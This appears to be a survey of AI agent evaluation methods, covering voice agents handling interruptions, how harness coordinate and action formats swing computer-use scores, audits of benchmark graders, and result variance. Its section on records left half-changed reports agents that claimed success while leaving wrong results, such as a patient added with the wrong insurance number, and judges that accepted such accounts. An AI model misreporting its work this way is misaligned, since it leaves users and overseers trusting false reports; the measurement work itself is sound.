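In some of the 140 cases, the caller makes five requests, and the tools take 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 seconds to return. While the tools are running, the caller asks for one result first, withdraws a request or adds a sixth. In other cases, the caller interrupts with a question while the agent is reading a list of five items. The harness transcribes the audio it has already played so that the interruption comes at the right item.

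Playback matters because an agent can send speech faster than the caller hears it. If the agent has sent all five items and the caller interrupts after the second, the harness discards the other three. An agent that treats everything it sent as heard won't repeat them. When the caller interrupted with a question, GPT-Realtime-2 left out an average of 80% of the items, compared with 7% for GPT-Live-1.

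The five agents tested resumed 74% of reports after the caller asked for a pause, but only 49% after a question. Adding a sixth request lowered the share of calls with a complete report from 80% to 59%. Scores for individual agents are rough because each had only 20 calls per condition.

The simulated caller behaved as planned in 699 of 700 conversations, but the agents didn't run under identical conditions. GPT-Live-1 needs a continuous stream of audio in real time, so it couldn't use the clock that stops. Grok Voice 3.0's interface made it wait for all its tools to finish before reporting anything, so its average delay of 51 seconds before announcing a result comes partly from the agent harness.

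### The right words at the wrong time

*DuplexAct-Bench* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the agent speaks at the right moment and says the right thing, and leaves out tool calls. Its 1,290 trials, in English and Chinese, cover six behaviours: interrupting the user, yielding to an interruption, carrying on despite harmless sounds, staying silent, speaking up without a request, and backchanneling. The audio plays at normal speed.

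To pass, the agent must meet the timing rule for that behaviour and score at least 2.5 out of 5 for content (for staying silent, only timing counts). GPT Realtime 2.1 had the best average content score for interrupting the user, 4.12, so a grader that read only the transcript would have ranked it first. But it passed at most 2.5% of those trials under any condition, because it almost always spoke too early or too late.

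When an agent fails a trial, the harness records all the remaining time as its delay. This avoids SentinelBench's problem of counting only successful runs towards reaction time, but a system that fails every trial can still appear fast. Two systems that passed no trials had the shortest average delay for speaking up without a request, 10.05 seconds each. Both took only the English trials in which nothing told the agent to speak, so the figure probably reflects how long those trials last.

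### Would real callers get the same results?

The main objection to τ-voice is that it simulates both the callers and the passage of time. Ray and colleagues tested the simulated clock by adding artificial five-second delays and saw no adverse effect on the agents' behaviour. The caller's processing took less than about 1.5 seconds in 95% of cases, so five seconds seems a reasonable margin for the models they used. Their check doesn't cover GPT-Live-1. Artificial Analysis runs that model with extra instructions and a caller that generates its speech in real time, so its score comes from a somewhat different test.

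The simulated caller's design is harder to defend. The caller has perfect memory, is more patient than most people, and reads the agent's transcript instead of listening, so mumbling wouldn't lower an agent's score. The reviewers understood the agent's speech in all 91 calls, so mumbling probably wasn't a problem in 2026, but the caller's patience may hide other problems.

The closest comparison is Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026). Paid participants speak to two agents, whose identities are hidden, about the same task, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas for under $45, and choose the one they prefer. For tasks that require tools, model judges check whether the agent made the right final tool call, excluding conversations in which the participant strayed from the task.

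Success rates with human callers are much higher. GPT-Realtime-1.5 succeeded in 85.1% of these calls, compared with 38.8% on τ-voice, and Gemini 3.8 Live succeeded in 93.2%, compared with 30.1%. But booking one appointment is much easier than handling several requests under a long policy, so the gap is only weak evidence that the simulated callers are too difficult.

The order of the models is more informative. For the twenty models in the November ranking that have both scores, the rank correlation is about 0.4 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). A good τ-voice score is therefore only a weak guide to which agent will do best on simple calls with real people. The different tasks and mixed test versions could account for much of the difference between the two rankings.

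People's preferences can't replace checking whether the agent completed the task. In August, participants liked Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal best, but it completed only 74.6% of its tasks. Some calls sounded successful even though the final tool call had failed, much as Mei Patel's did.

A direct test would have people call the agents using τ-voice's own scripts, and would compare the scores and causes of failure with those from simulated calls. Ray and colleagues list studies with human users as future work.

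## Harness²: how mouse and keyboard formats change a score

A computer-use agent outputs text, which the agent harness must turn into mouse or keyboard events before anything happens on the screen. Agent harnesses do this in different ways, and the choice of method can change which of two models scores higher.

### From text to a click

Suppose the agent wants to click a Save button:

1. The model chooses an action, in this case a left click.
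2. It writes the action and the position as text, such as `computer_use(action="left_click", coordinate=[500, 250])`.
3. The agent harness parses the text and checks that the action exists and its arguments have the right form.
4. It converts the position into a pixel on the desktop.
5. It moves the pointer there and sends a press and a release of the mouse button.

The numbers in step 2 only mean something if the model and the agent harness use the same convention. Here they are positions on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. On a desktop of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the conversion is:

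*x* = 500 / 999 × 1,920 ≈ 961

*y* = 250 / 999 × 1,080 ≈ 270

Rounding rules can shift the result by a pixel, which rarely matters. Using the wrong convention matters much more. A harness that reads the same numbers as desktop pixels clicks at (500, 250), about 460 pixels too far left. If it reads them as pixels in a 1,280-by-720 screenshot, it clicks at (750, 375). All three positions are valid, so no error message appears, and the tester may conclude that the model can't find buttons.

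Models also differ in the coordinate format they usually use. *DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026), a test of dragging, asked Claude and GPT models for pixels, Kimi-K2.5 for fractions between 0 and 1, and Qwen models for positions on a grid from 0 to 1,000.

Resizing causes similar errors. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, some Claude models shrink a 1,920-by-1,080 image to 1,456 by 819 and give coordinates for the smaller version. They would place a button at the center of the screen, (960, 540), at about (728, 410). If the harness doesn't scale the coordinates back up, the click lands 232 pixels too far left and 130 too high. The error is almost zero near the top-left corner and grows towards the bottom right, so the agent might open menus correctly but miss the OK button.

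Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. Developers can avoid it by shrinking the screenshot themselves and scaling the coordinates back up. They can also have the interface reject oversized images so that the problem doesn't go unnoticed.

### 126 agent harnesses

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, measured how much such choices affect a score. Their framework, Harness², keeps the model and the tasks the same and changes the agent harness. They tested eight models on 55 OSWorld tasks, using every valid combination of these options:

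- **Action interface.** The first option is a single tool, `computer_use`, with positions on the 0–999 grid. The second is a set of separate functions, such as `click` and `drag`, which take pixels. The third lets the model write short Python programs that control the mouse and keyboard.
- **Output format.** The model writes its actions as native tool calls, as lines in a Python block, or as JSON, a common text format for data.
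- **History and screenshots.** The model receives the full text of its earlier steps, the full text of recent steps with brief notes on older ones, or only brief notes. The first two options come with 1, 5 or 10 screenshots, and the third with just the current one, which makes seven combinations.
- **Screenshot size.** The model sees the desktop at 1,920 by 1,080 or 1,280 by 720 pixels. The desktop itself stays the same size.

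This gives 3 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 126 agent harnesses and 6,930 runs per model. Each run is limited to 50 steps, and a step can contain several actions.

One comparison changed only the action interface. Kimi K3 scored 87.66 out of 100 with separate functions and 32.72 with the single tool, while Qwen3.8 Flash Next rose from 28.90 to 81.64. A tester who tried only one interface would have missed that the models' ranking reverses with the other.

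The reversal extends beyond one setup. Across 18 pairs of otherwise identical agent harnesses, switching from the single tool to separate functions raised Kimi K3's score by an average of 38.5 points and lowered Qwen3.8's by an average of 34.5.

The table shows each model's scores across all 126 agent harnesses. The middle range leaves out the highest and lowest tenth.

| Model | Mean | Middle range | Worst | Best |
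|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.3 | 84.3–94.2 | 58.0 | 94.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.6 | 52.5–88.3 | 14.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 72.9 | 49.8–86.9 | 9.1 | 92.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 68.0 | 38.9–86.7 | 10.9 | 90.7 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 62.9 | 39.4–79.6 | 24.4 | 88.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.3 | 33.0–90.5 | 3.8 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24.6 | 3.6–70.5 | 1.8 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.5 | 1.9–43.6 | 0.0 | 56.0 |

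GPT-6 Astra is by far the least sensitive. Kimi K3 has the highest single score in the table but only the sixth-highest mean.

The output format can also affect the score, and the effect depends on the interface. Switching Qwen3.8 from native tool calls to Python blocks lowered its score by 2.1 points with the single tool and raised it by 14.5 points with separate functions.

### A click in square brackets

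In one task, the agent has to insert an audio file into a presentation. Qwen3.8 did this in 13 steps with the single tool, but with separate functions it never clicked anything and scored zero.

The `click` function requires two whole numbers, but Qwen3.8 output `x=[780], y=[126]`. The brackets turn each number into a list, so the agent harness rejected the call. Qwen3.8 may have added them because the single tool takes the position as a list. By default, Harness² resends the same request after an invalid response, without including an error message. After three invalid responses, the run ends with a score of zero.

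Across the 55 tasks, changing the interface raised the number of Qwen3.8 runs that ended this way from 2 to 20. Even if all 18 additional runs would otherwise have earned full marks, they would explain only about 33 of the 53 points lost. The number of runs that used up all 50 steps rose from 2 to 16, so Qwen3.8 also did worse when its calls were valid.

Format errors explain much more of Kimi K3's low mean. They ended 34.4% of its runs, more than half of these at the first step. Since all of these runs scored zero, its other runs must have averaged about 89 points, close to GPT-6 Astra's overall mean. Those other runs may have been somewhat easier, but Kimi K3's low mean is still a poor measure of how well it operates a desktop.

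An agent harness can also return an error message, as the shop's functions do in τ²-bench. When Zhao and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8, the model corrected 98.7% of its invalid responses within the three attempts. In the audio task, it first put both coordinates in `x` and left out `y`. After reading the error, it sent a valid click and finished the task.

A valid click doesn't guarantee success, and 38% of the runs with at least one such correction still scored zero. In the three setups that Zhao and colleagues compared directly, error messages raised the score by 1.5 to 4.4 points. All three setups used the single tool. Qwen3.8 makes few format errors with that tool, so the benefit could be much larger with separate functions.

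### How much the agent remembers

Cutting the history to brief notes lowered all eight models' mean scores when they had only the current screenshot. The losses ranged from 6.7 points for Qwen3.5 to 24.5 for DeepSeek, and even GPT-6 Astra lost 11.5. A note that records only a button click may leave the agent without the information it saw on the page that opened.

More screenshots help up to a point. With full text history, Qwen3.8 averaged 76.9 points with one screenshot, 84.9 with three, and about 82.5 with four, five or ten. The best number of screenshots changed between repeats, so three isn't clearly better than five. Going from five to ten changed the eight models' means by less than two points, which may not justify processing twice as many images.

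Larger screenshots don't always improve scores either. Qwen3.8 27B, which Zhao and colleagues tested separately, averaged 71.9 points with the smaller screenshots and 54.4 with the larger ones, while DeepSeek did better with the larger ones.

### The Harness Index

To combine a model's average score and its consistency in one number, Zhao and colleagues propose the Harness Index. For one task, it is:

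HI = 100 − √( (1/*H*) × Σ (100 − *s*ₕ)² )

Here *s*ₕ is the score with agent harness *h*, and *H* is the number of agent harnesses (126). The formula squares each score's distance from 100, averages the squares, takes the square root and subtracts it from 100. Squaring makes large failures count more. The model's overall index is the average over all tasks.

Suppose a model scores 100 with half the agent harnesses and 0 with the other half. The average squared distance from 100 is (0 + 10,000) / 2 = 5,000, and its square root is about 70.7, so the index is 100 − 70.7 = 29.3. A model that always scores 50 has an index of 50, although both models have a mean score of 50.

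GPT-6 Astra has the highest index, 73.6, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 57.3. Kimi K3 has 38.2 despite its excellent best score.

The second model in the example is mostly hypothetical, because OSWorld usually scores a task as pass or fail. On a pass-or-fail task, the index depends only on how many of the 126 runs succeed, so it can't distinguish a model that always fails with certain agent harnesses from one that fails at random with all of them. Repeated runs with each agent harness would show the difference, but most conditions had only one run.

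### What changed along with the interface

The study's biggest effect is hard to explain because switching from the single tool to separate functions changes the action names, the argument format and the coordinate system all at once. Kimi K3 may perform better with pixel coordinates than with grid coordinates, or it may perform poorly with the single tool's format. Testing separate functions with grid coordinates would help distinguish these explanations.

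Treating invalid responses strictly also makes the differences larger than they would be in many products. A developer who saw a third of all runs end in format errors would probably add an error message or repair the brackets automatically. The results are therefore better evidence of how much can go wrong when nobody adapts the agent harness than of what users normally experience.

The overall scores seem fairly stable. Zhao and colleagues ran the full set three times for Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek, and the Harness Index varied by at most 2.75 points. But 55 tasks are a small sample of desktop work.

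Training may reduce the problem. Qwen3.8 27B's mean score rose from 63.2 to 68.3 after further training on about 300,000 recorded steps, a tenth of them collected with all 126 agent harnesses. Without a comparison model trained only on the other 90%, it's unclear how much the variety of harnesses contributed.

### The best agent harness or a common one?

A tester who compares several models can give each one the agent harness that suits it best, or give them all the same one.

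The argument for testing each model in its best setup is that developers can choose how to run a model, so a score from an unsuitable setup is a poor guide to the performance they would get. Anthropic recommends starting with screenshots of 1,280 by 720 pixels for its Claude 4.6 models and 1,920 by 1,080 for Opus 4.7, so a single fixed size would disadvantage one or the other. The drawback is that a well-funded team can try hundreds of setups and a small team can't, so the scores partly measure that effort.

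Using the same agent harness for every model avoids this. *ChartAct* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026), a test of interactive charts, gave every model the same actions and prompts so that differences in score would mainly reflect the models. A shared harness also helps a company that wants to replace the model in an existing product without rebuilding everything around it.

But a common agent harness isn't neutral, since Kimi K3 wins with one interface and Qwen3.8 with another.

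For a single headline score, the best agent harness is probably the better choice, as long as the tester selects it on separate practice tasks. Picking the highest of 126 scores on the test itself would reward luck, because even three repeats of the same Qwen3.8 setup had means ranging from 70.5 to 83.0.

To measure how well a model handles unfamiliar setups, a tester needs several common agent harnesses. Running a full set of 126 is expensive, but a handful with different action interfaces would capture much of the variation, since the interface had the largest average effect for six of the eight models.

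### When the screen itself gets bigger

Harness² resizes the screenshot but not the desktop. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) resized the desktop itself, running 226 tasks in imitation business software at three screen resolutions, with actions in pixel coordinates. The table shows success on the 136 simple tasks, such as picking a date.

| Agent | 1,024 × 768 | 1,920 × 1,080 | 4K |
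|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% |

Cristescu and colleagues attribute the decline to agents misplacing their clicks on a larger screen. Shrinking the screenshot probably also contributes. When an agent harness reduces a 4K screenshot to 1,280 by 720, a checkbox 16 pixels wide becomes about 5 pixels wide, and the model may hardly see it.

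A bigger screen can also help, because more of the page is visible at once. On the complex tasks, UiPath's agent with GPT-5 rose from 17.9% at the lowest resolution to 28.4% at the middle one, then fell to 11.9% at 4K. These are 2025 models, and some newer ones accept larger images, so the drop at 4K may be smaller today. UiPath built both the test and the best agent in the table. Still, a score from one screen size doesn't carry over to another.

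### Drags

A click needs one position, while a drag needs at least two and sometimes a whole path. Bout and colleagues found that 50 of 361 OSWorld tasks require a drag, most often to select spreadsheet cells or text. An agent that failed all 50 could still score 86%.

In their own test, the model gets a single screenshot and must give the start and end points of a drag. Claude Opus 4.7 got 27.7% right and GPT-5.4 got 25.7%. These scores probably understate what the models can do, because the models had no chance to look at the result and try again.

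The grading is also narrow. When a user widens a box by its right edge, moving the mouse slightly up or down makes no difference, but the test accepts only a small area around one end point. The researchers trained their own model, which scored 35.3%, on examples that follow the same rule.

One result looks more like a conversion error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 0% on selecting text and cells, but 26.0% on sliders and 16.8% on resizing. Most of the text and cell screenshots exceed the size limits Anthropic gives for its Claude 4.6 models, while the slider and resizing screenshots fit within them. Sonnet 4.5 would get scores like these if it has the same limits and nobody scaled its coordinates back. But it may just be bad at selecting small text and cells.

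Some drags can't be reduced to a start point and an end point. Rotating a picture means moving the mouse along a curve, and a person watches the picture and stops at the right angle. Hu, Lin and Shou (2025), in *ShowUI-π*, built a small model that similarly receives new images as it moves the mouse. It produces a series of positions, each with the mouse button down or up, so a click is a drag with no movement.

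Their test, ScreenDrag, has 505 tasks in five groups: moving files, editing slides, editing video, handwriting and solving CAPTCHAs. It scores them in two ways:

- In the offline test, the model always continues from the correct recorded position, and the harness measures how far its next movement is from the recording. Errors can't build up.
- In the online test, the model continues from where its own last movement ended. The harness finds the nearest point in a recording of the drag and shows the model the matching image, as long as the two are within 20 pixels of each other.

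ShowUI-π ended its drags in the right place 78.6% of the time offline but completed only 27.0% of the online tasks. A small error early in a drag affects every later movement, so a test that corrects the model after each movement can greatly overstate its ability.

The best other agent, Gemini 2.5's computer-use model, completed 22.2% of the tasks online. Scores differed widely between task groups. OpenCUA-7B, which outputs ordinary drag commands, completed 99.0% of the file-moving tasks, so these commands are good enough for straight lines. ShowUI-π completed only 13.1% of the file-moving tasks but scored 34.3% on handwriting, where OpenCUA-7B scored zero.

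The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other agents. They had only three steps per task, OpenAI's Operator refused to solve CAPTCHAs, and Gemini kept trying to open a browser when asked to write by hand. The online test can also reject good drags, because it has images only for the recorded path. For example, an agent can rotate a picture by 45 degrees with the mouse close to it or far away, but if it drags in a wider circle than the recording, it may leave the 20-pixel margin.

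### Hovering, scrolling and double-clicking

Some information appears only while the pointer rests on something. In Huang and colleagues' test, the agent answers 1,440 questions about charts that it has to explore by hovering, zooming or dragging. One pie chart's label shows oxygen's share as 52.6%, but the question asks for the amount, so the agent has to hover over the slice to find the answer, 4,500.

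Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.3%. Agents often guessed from the first screenshot or hovered over the neighbouring data point, which gave them a plausible but wrong number. The agent harness must let the agent move the pointer without clicking, and must leave the pointer in place until the screenshot has been taken.

Scrolling has no standard format. OSWorld's commands, which *SCUBA* (2025) also uses, scroll by a given amount at a given position. In Harness², neither the single tool nor the separate functions accept a position for scrolling, so the agent has to move the pointer first or it may scroll the wrong panel. The single tool's scroll argument is called `pixels`, but it counts notches of the mouse wheel and accepts only values from −100 to 100. If a model treats the value as pixels and passes −300, it gets an error.

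Scroll direction is another source of mistakes. In Harness², positive numbers scroll up, though some people would expect them to scroll down. In the *T2T Technical Report* (2026), when a model correctly chose to scroll, it picked the right direction 67.9% of the time, and 87.8% after extra training. Cristescu and colleagues also saw agents keep scrolling down when the content they needed was further up.

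Windows registers a double-click only if the two clicks come within half a second. An agent that sends one click per step is far too slow and makes two single clicks instead, so it needs one command that sends both. In OSWorld this command is `doubleClick`. The separate functions in Harness² use `click` with a count of 2 and reject `doubleClick` as an unknown function. A slow machine could still stretch the gap between the clicks beyond the limit. The test harness can check for this before a run by double-clicking a file and confirming that it opens.

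## Checking the grader: an audit of 150 failed runs

Even if every click lands where the agent intended, the grader can still fail a successful run (a false negative) or pass a failed one (a false positive). To look for false negatives, Dong, Ma and colleagues re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026).

### How the audit worked

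The team audited published runs instead of running agents itself. Each run includes the screenshots and the agent's actions and reasoning. Of the 150 runs, 57 came from three agents' results on the repaired OSWorld, and 93 came from a collection of web runs that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) published in *AgentRewardBench*.

The web runs come from WebArena and three other benchmarks: VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images; WorkArena, which uses the business software ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, whose questions the agent must answer from the open web. The team took similar numbers of runs from each benchmark and alternated between agents so that no single agent dominated the sample.

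Each run then got one of four labels:

- Genuine failure: the agent didn't do the task.
- False negative: the agent did the task, but the grader rejected the result.
- Broken task: the instruction, the stored answer or the environment made success impossible.
- Unclear: the recording doesn't contain enough evidence.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently labelled all 150 runs and named a cause for each genuine failure. They disagreed about the label or the cause in 74 runs. Two groups of people, working separately and without seeing the models' labels, reviewed those 74 runs and 30 of the 76 on which the models agreed. The groups' label stood when they agreed, and a majority vote settled the other reviewed runs. The 46 runs that people didn't review kept the models' shared label, so the audit would have missed any mistake that both models made there.

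### Twenty-three wrong verdicts

Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. False negatives made up 10.7% of all 150 verdicts (6.7% to 16.6%) and broken tasks 4.7% (2.3% to 9.3%). Another 3.3% were unclear.

The table gives the counts for each benchmark. The intervals in the first five rows are calculated from those counts by the same method as for the total.

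| Benchmark | Runs | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% | 9.8–29.4% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% | 9.7–41.9% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% | 4.5–32.1% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% | 0–13.8% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% | 9.7–41.9% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% | 10.4–22.0% |

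The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Even WorkArena's zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%.

The intervals also account only for chance in which runs were sampled. On the 104 runs that both models and both human groups reviewed, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong. These runs were harder than average because they include every case on which the models disagreed. Still, the choice of reviewer seems to affect the estimated error rate about as much as the choice of runs.

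Screenshots matter too. Without them, GPT-5.5 found eight false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten.

### A book list, a missing battery and a CAPTCHA

In one of the false negatives, a WebArena agent had to find which of the forum's top ten posts about books recommend a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the grader failed it. Dong and colleagues attribute WebArena's false negatives to the way it matches answers.

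One of OSWorld's broken tasks involves the battery percentage. Linux lists a computer's batteries in the folder `/sys/class/power_supply`, which is empty on OSWorld's virtual machine. The machine has no battery, so no agent can complete the task.

All five broken runs from AssistantBench involve the live web. AssistantBench tasks start at a search engine and can lead to any website. Lù and colleagues had already switched the search engine to DuckDuckGo because the original blocked automated browsers. An agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, then tried Google and met a CAPTCHA.

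Of the 150 failures, 122 were genuine, and many of these were easy to recognise. The most common cause, found in 36 of the 122, was repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". A simple program could flag such runs by looking for repeated actions on an unchanged screen, although a slow page would look the same.

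Auditors need rules for when to overturn a grader's verdict. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers change a failure to a success only if the run demonstrably meets the requirements and a known weakness of the grader explains the rejection. They check the state of the website first, then screenshots, and don't accept the agent's own memory of having done something as evidence. They publish the original score next to the corrected one.

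### How often graders pass failed runs

The audit covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often graders pass a run that should have failed. Lù and colleagues' collection can, because it includes runs with both pass and fail verdicts. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs from four agents, and the researchers compared the labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' scripted graders and of 12 model judges.

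About 16% of the runs that the scripted graders passed had failed, and the graders rejected 44% of the runs that had succeeded. The model judges were more lenient. At least 30% of the runs that each judge passed had failed.

The table shows what this does to success rates on WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | Scripted grader | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
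| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

Both automatic methods scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher. The figures imply that at least 35% of the failure verdicts on Claude were wrong, compared with at least 5% of those on Llama. Because this share differs between agents, a tester can't correct every agent's score by the audit's average, and the correction may well be larger for better agents.

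AssistantBench had the least reliable passes. Of the runs its scripted grader marked as passes, only 25% had succeeded, though this figure may rest on very few runs.

False negatives in the scripts can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that can inspect the computer's files after a run. It passed 28 runs that OSWorld's official graders had failed. On closer inspection, the official grader was at fault in about 18 of them.

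Model judges have improved, but they still pass many failed runs. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs with human labels. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, passed about 11% of the failed runs overall and about 30% of those in a subset of difficult cases.

A typical mistake by judges is to accept the agent's account of what it did. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. The OSReward experiments suggest why this happens. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the judges' verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges were given changed only 5% to 7%. Using several judges hardly helps, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority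 vote of the best three was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone.

How much a judge's errors change a score depends on how many runs really failed. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Rosset, Sharma and colleagues had people label 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by a small agent. WebJudge, the benchmark's own judge, passed 40% of the failed runs. The published error rates imply that only about 16% of the runs had succeeded, and that WebJudge would have reported a success rate of roughly 48%. For the stronger agents in the original study, WebJudge's wrong passes and wrong failures had largely cancelled out.

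Rosset and colleagues' own judge, which looks for evidence on each requirement separately, passed only 8% of the failed runs. But it also rejected 31% of the successful ones, so it would underestimate a good agent's success rate.

Human labels can also be disputed. Rosset and colleagues reread 30 of the runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled successful, and rejected eight. Part of the disagreement comes from different standards. Rosset and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent buys the right product but adds a warranty the user didn't request.

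### Records left half-changed

A failure verdict can be correct and still not show that the agent did damage. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 28 tasks in Windows programs, including software for payroll and for patient records. Each run starts on a fresh virtual machine. The harness saves snapshots of the relevant files and records before and after the run, and a program compares them. If the task is to add a patient, the program accepts the new patient's record and no other change to the database.

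Suppose an agent has to pay a $400 invoice from an account that holds $1,000, then mark the invoice as paid. The table shows four possible runs. "Success" and "failure" describe what the agent reported, while "valid" and "invalid" describe the records it left.

| What the agent does | Balance | Invoice | Check of the invoice field | Comparison of snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops before paying | $1,000 | Unpaid | Fail | Valid failure |
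| Pays, then runs out of time | $600 | Unpaid | Fail | Invalid failure |
| Pays and marks the invoice | $600 | Paid | Pass | Valid success |
| Pays twice and marks the invoice | $200 | Paid | Pass | Invalid success |

Checking the invoice field can't distinguish the first two runs. But after the second, $400 is gone and the invoice still looks unpaid, so the next person or agent will probably pay it again. Checking only the balance wouldn't help, because the second run would pass.

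Reintjes and colleagues call a run atomic if it ends in a valid success or a valid failure. GPT-5.4's runs were atomic in all 28 tasks, but it completed only one of them, so atomicity means little without the success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.6% of the tasks, and its runs were atomic in 89.3%. Kimi K2.5 completed 42.9% and left invalid results in 35.7%.

When the agents had instructions written by experts, five of the 168 runs were invalid failures, where the agent admitted failure but left records half-changed, and 19 were invalid successes, where it claimed success but the result was wrong. In one invalid success, the agent added a patient with the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890 and reported that it was done. A grader that only checked whether the patient existed would have passed this run.

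These rates are rough because each agent tried each task once with these instructions. The comparison covers only the files, records and windows that the harness monitors, so it would miss changes anywhere else.

### Grading along the way

Snapshots show what changed, but not where the run went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. OSWorld 2.0's checkpoints also give partial credit, but they apply to the final state, while OSWorld-Pro's grader reads the whole trajectory. It answers four questions about each step: which subgoal the step targets, whether that subgoal is possible, whether the step makes progress, and whether it completes the subgoal.

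This reveals problems that a final score can't. Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal in one run but spent 59 steps in a row on irrelevant actions. Only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 89% of Opus 5's, so MiniMax's developers would know to work on clicking.

Claude Opus 5 completed all the feasible subgoals in 75.7% of OSWorld-Pro's tasks and scored 83.4% on OSWorld. Wang and colleagues reasonably take the lower score as a sign that their benchmark is harder. But the gap doesn't show that OSWorld passes runs that should fail, because OSWorld-Pro's tasks use more applications and many other versions of Linux. To compare the grading methods, a tester would have to grade the same runs with both.

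The detail also depends on the judge's accuracy. People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling the original runs, which is too slow to repeat for every new model, so GPT-5.6 Sol grades the new ones. It scored 94.3 on whether a step completes a subgoal, where 100 means perfect agreement with the human labels, close to a second person's 97.6. It agreed less with the labels on whether a step makes progress (74.7, compared with the second person's 94.1) and whether a subgoal is possible (61.9, compared with 91.6).

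The judge got the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right. A task has about nine subgoals, and one misjudged subgoal can turn a pass into a failure. If the mistakes were independent, about 43% of the tasks would contain at least one. They probably cluster in a few difficult tasks, so the real share should be lower. Even so, a gap of one or two points between models means little, as do small differences in how often clicks make progress. The difference between 39% and 89% is far too large to come from the judge alone.

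Where possible, a script that checks the final records is still the safer way to decide whether a run passed. The step-by-step labels are more useful for finding out why a run failed.

### Two tests for a grader

Testers can find some grading errors before any real agent attempts the task. They can run a reference solution, a sequence of actions known to be correct, and check that it passes. They can also run an agent that does nothing and check that it fails. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) did both on five software engineering tasks. All five reference solutions passed and all five do-nothing runs failed.

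If the reference solution fails, either the task is broken or the grader is too strict. This test would have exposed the battery task, because nobody could have produced a reference solution on that machine. The test needs repeating because a task on the live web can pass at release and break a month later.

If the do-nothing agent passes, the grader is accepting the starting state, perhaps because an earlier run left the right item in the cart. For some tasks, though, leaving the database unchanged is correct, such as when the agent should refuse to change an order that the shop has already processed. To check the grader on these tasks, the tester needs an agent that makes the forbidden change, and the grader must fail it.

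Both tests miss the grader's error in the book task, because a reference answer in the expected wording passes and an empty answer fails. The grader still rejects the same five books in another format. Both tests also miss the double payment, because the single correct payment passes and doing nothing fails.

To catch these errors, the tester needs several correct solutions and some plausible wrong ones. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents as office coworkers, comes with about seven deliberately wrong paths per task, and each must fail the checks written for it. In these tests, 92.8% of the checks reject at least one wrong path. The other 7.2% reject none, so they might pass every run.

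For the invoice, the wrong paths could include paying twice, paying the wrong supplier, and stopping after the payment without marking the invoice as paid. A grader that checks only the invoice field would pass the double payment and probably the payment to the wrong supplier.

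## How much results vary when a test is repeated

Two runs of the same test can give the same score even when many tasks have different outcomes. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests how agents handle parts of an interface, such as sliders. In two runs with the same settings, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks both times, but 17.3% of the tasks (about 48) changed outcome, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

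Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

### Finding the source of a difference

To find out where the variation comes from, a tester can repeat one part of the test and keep everything else fixed.

| Possible source | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Model sampling | Send the model the same saved screenshot and history many times, one request at a time |
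| The provider's servers | Send identical requests at temperature 0, at quiet and busy times |
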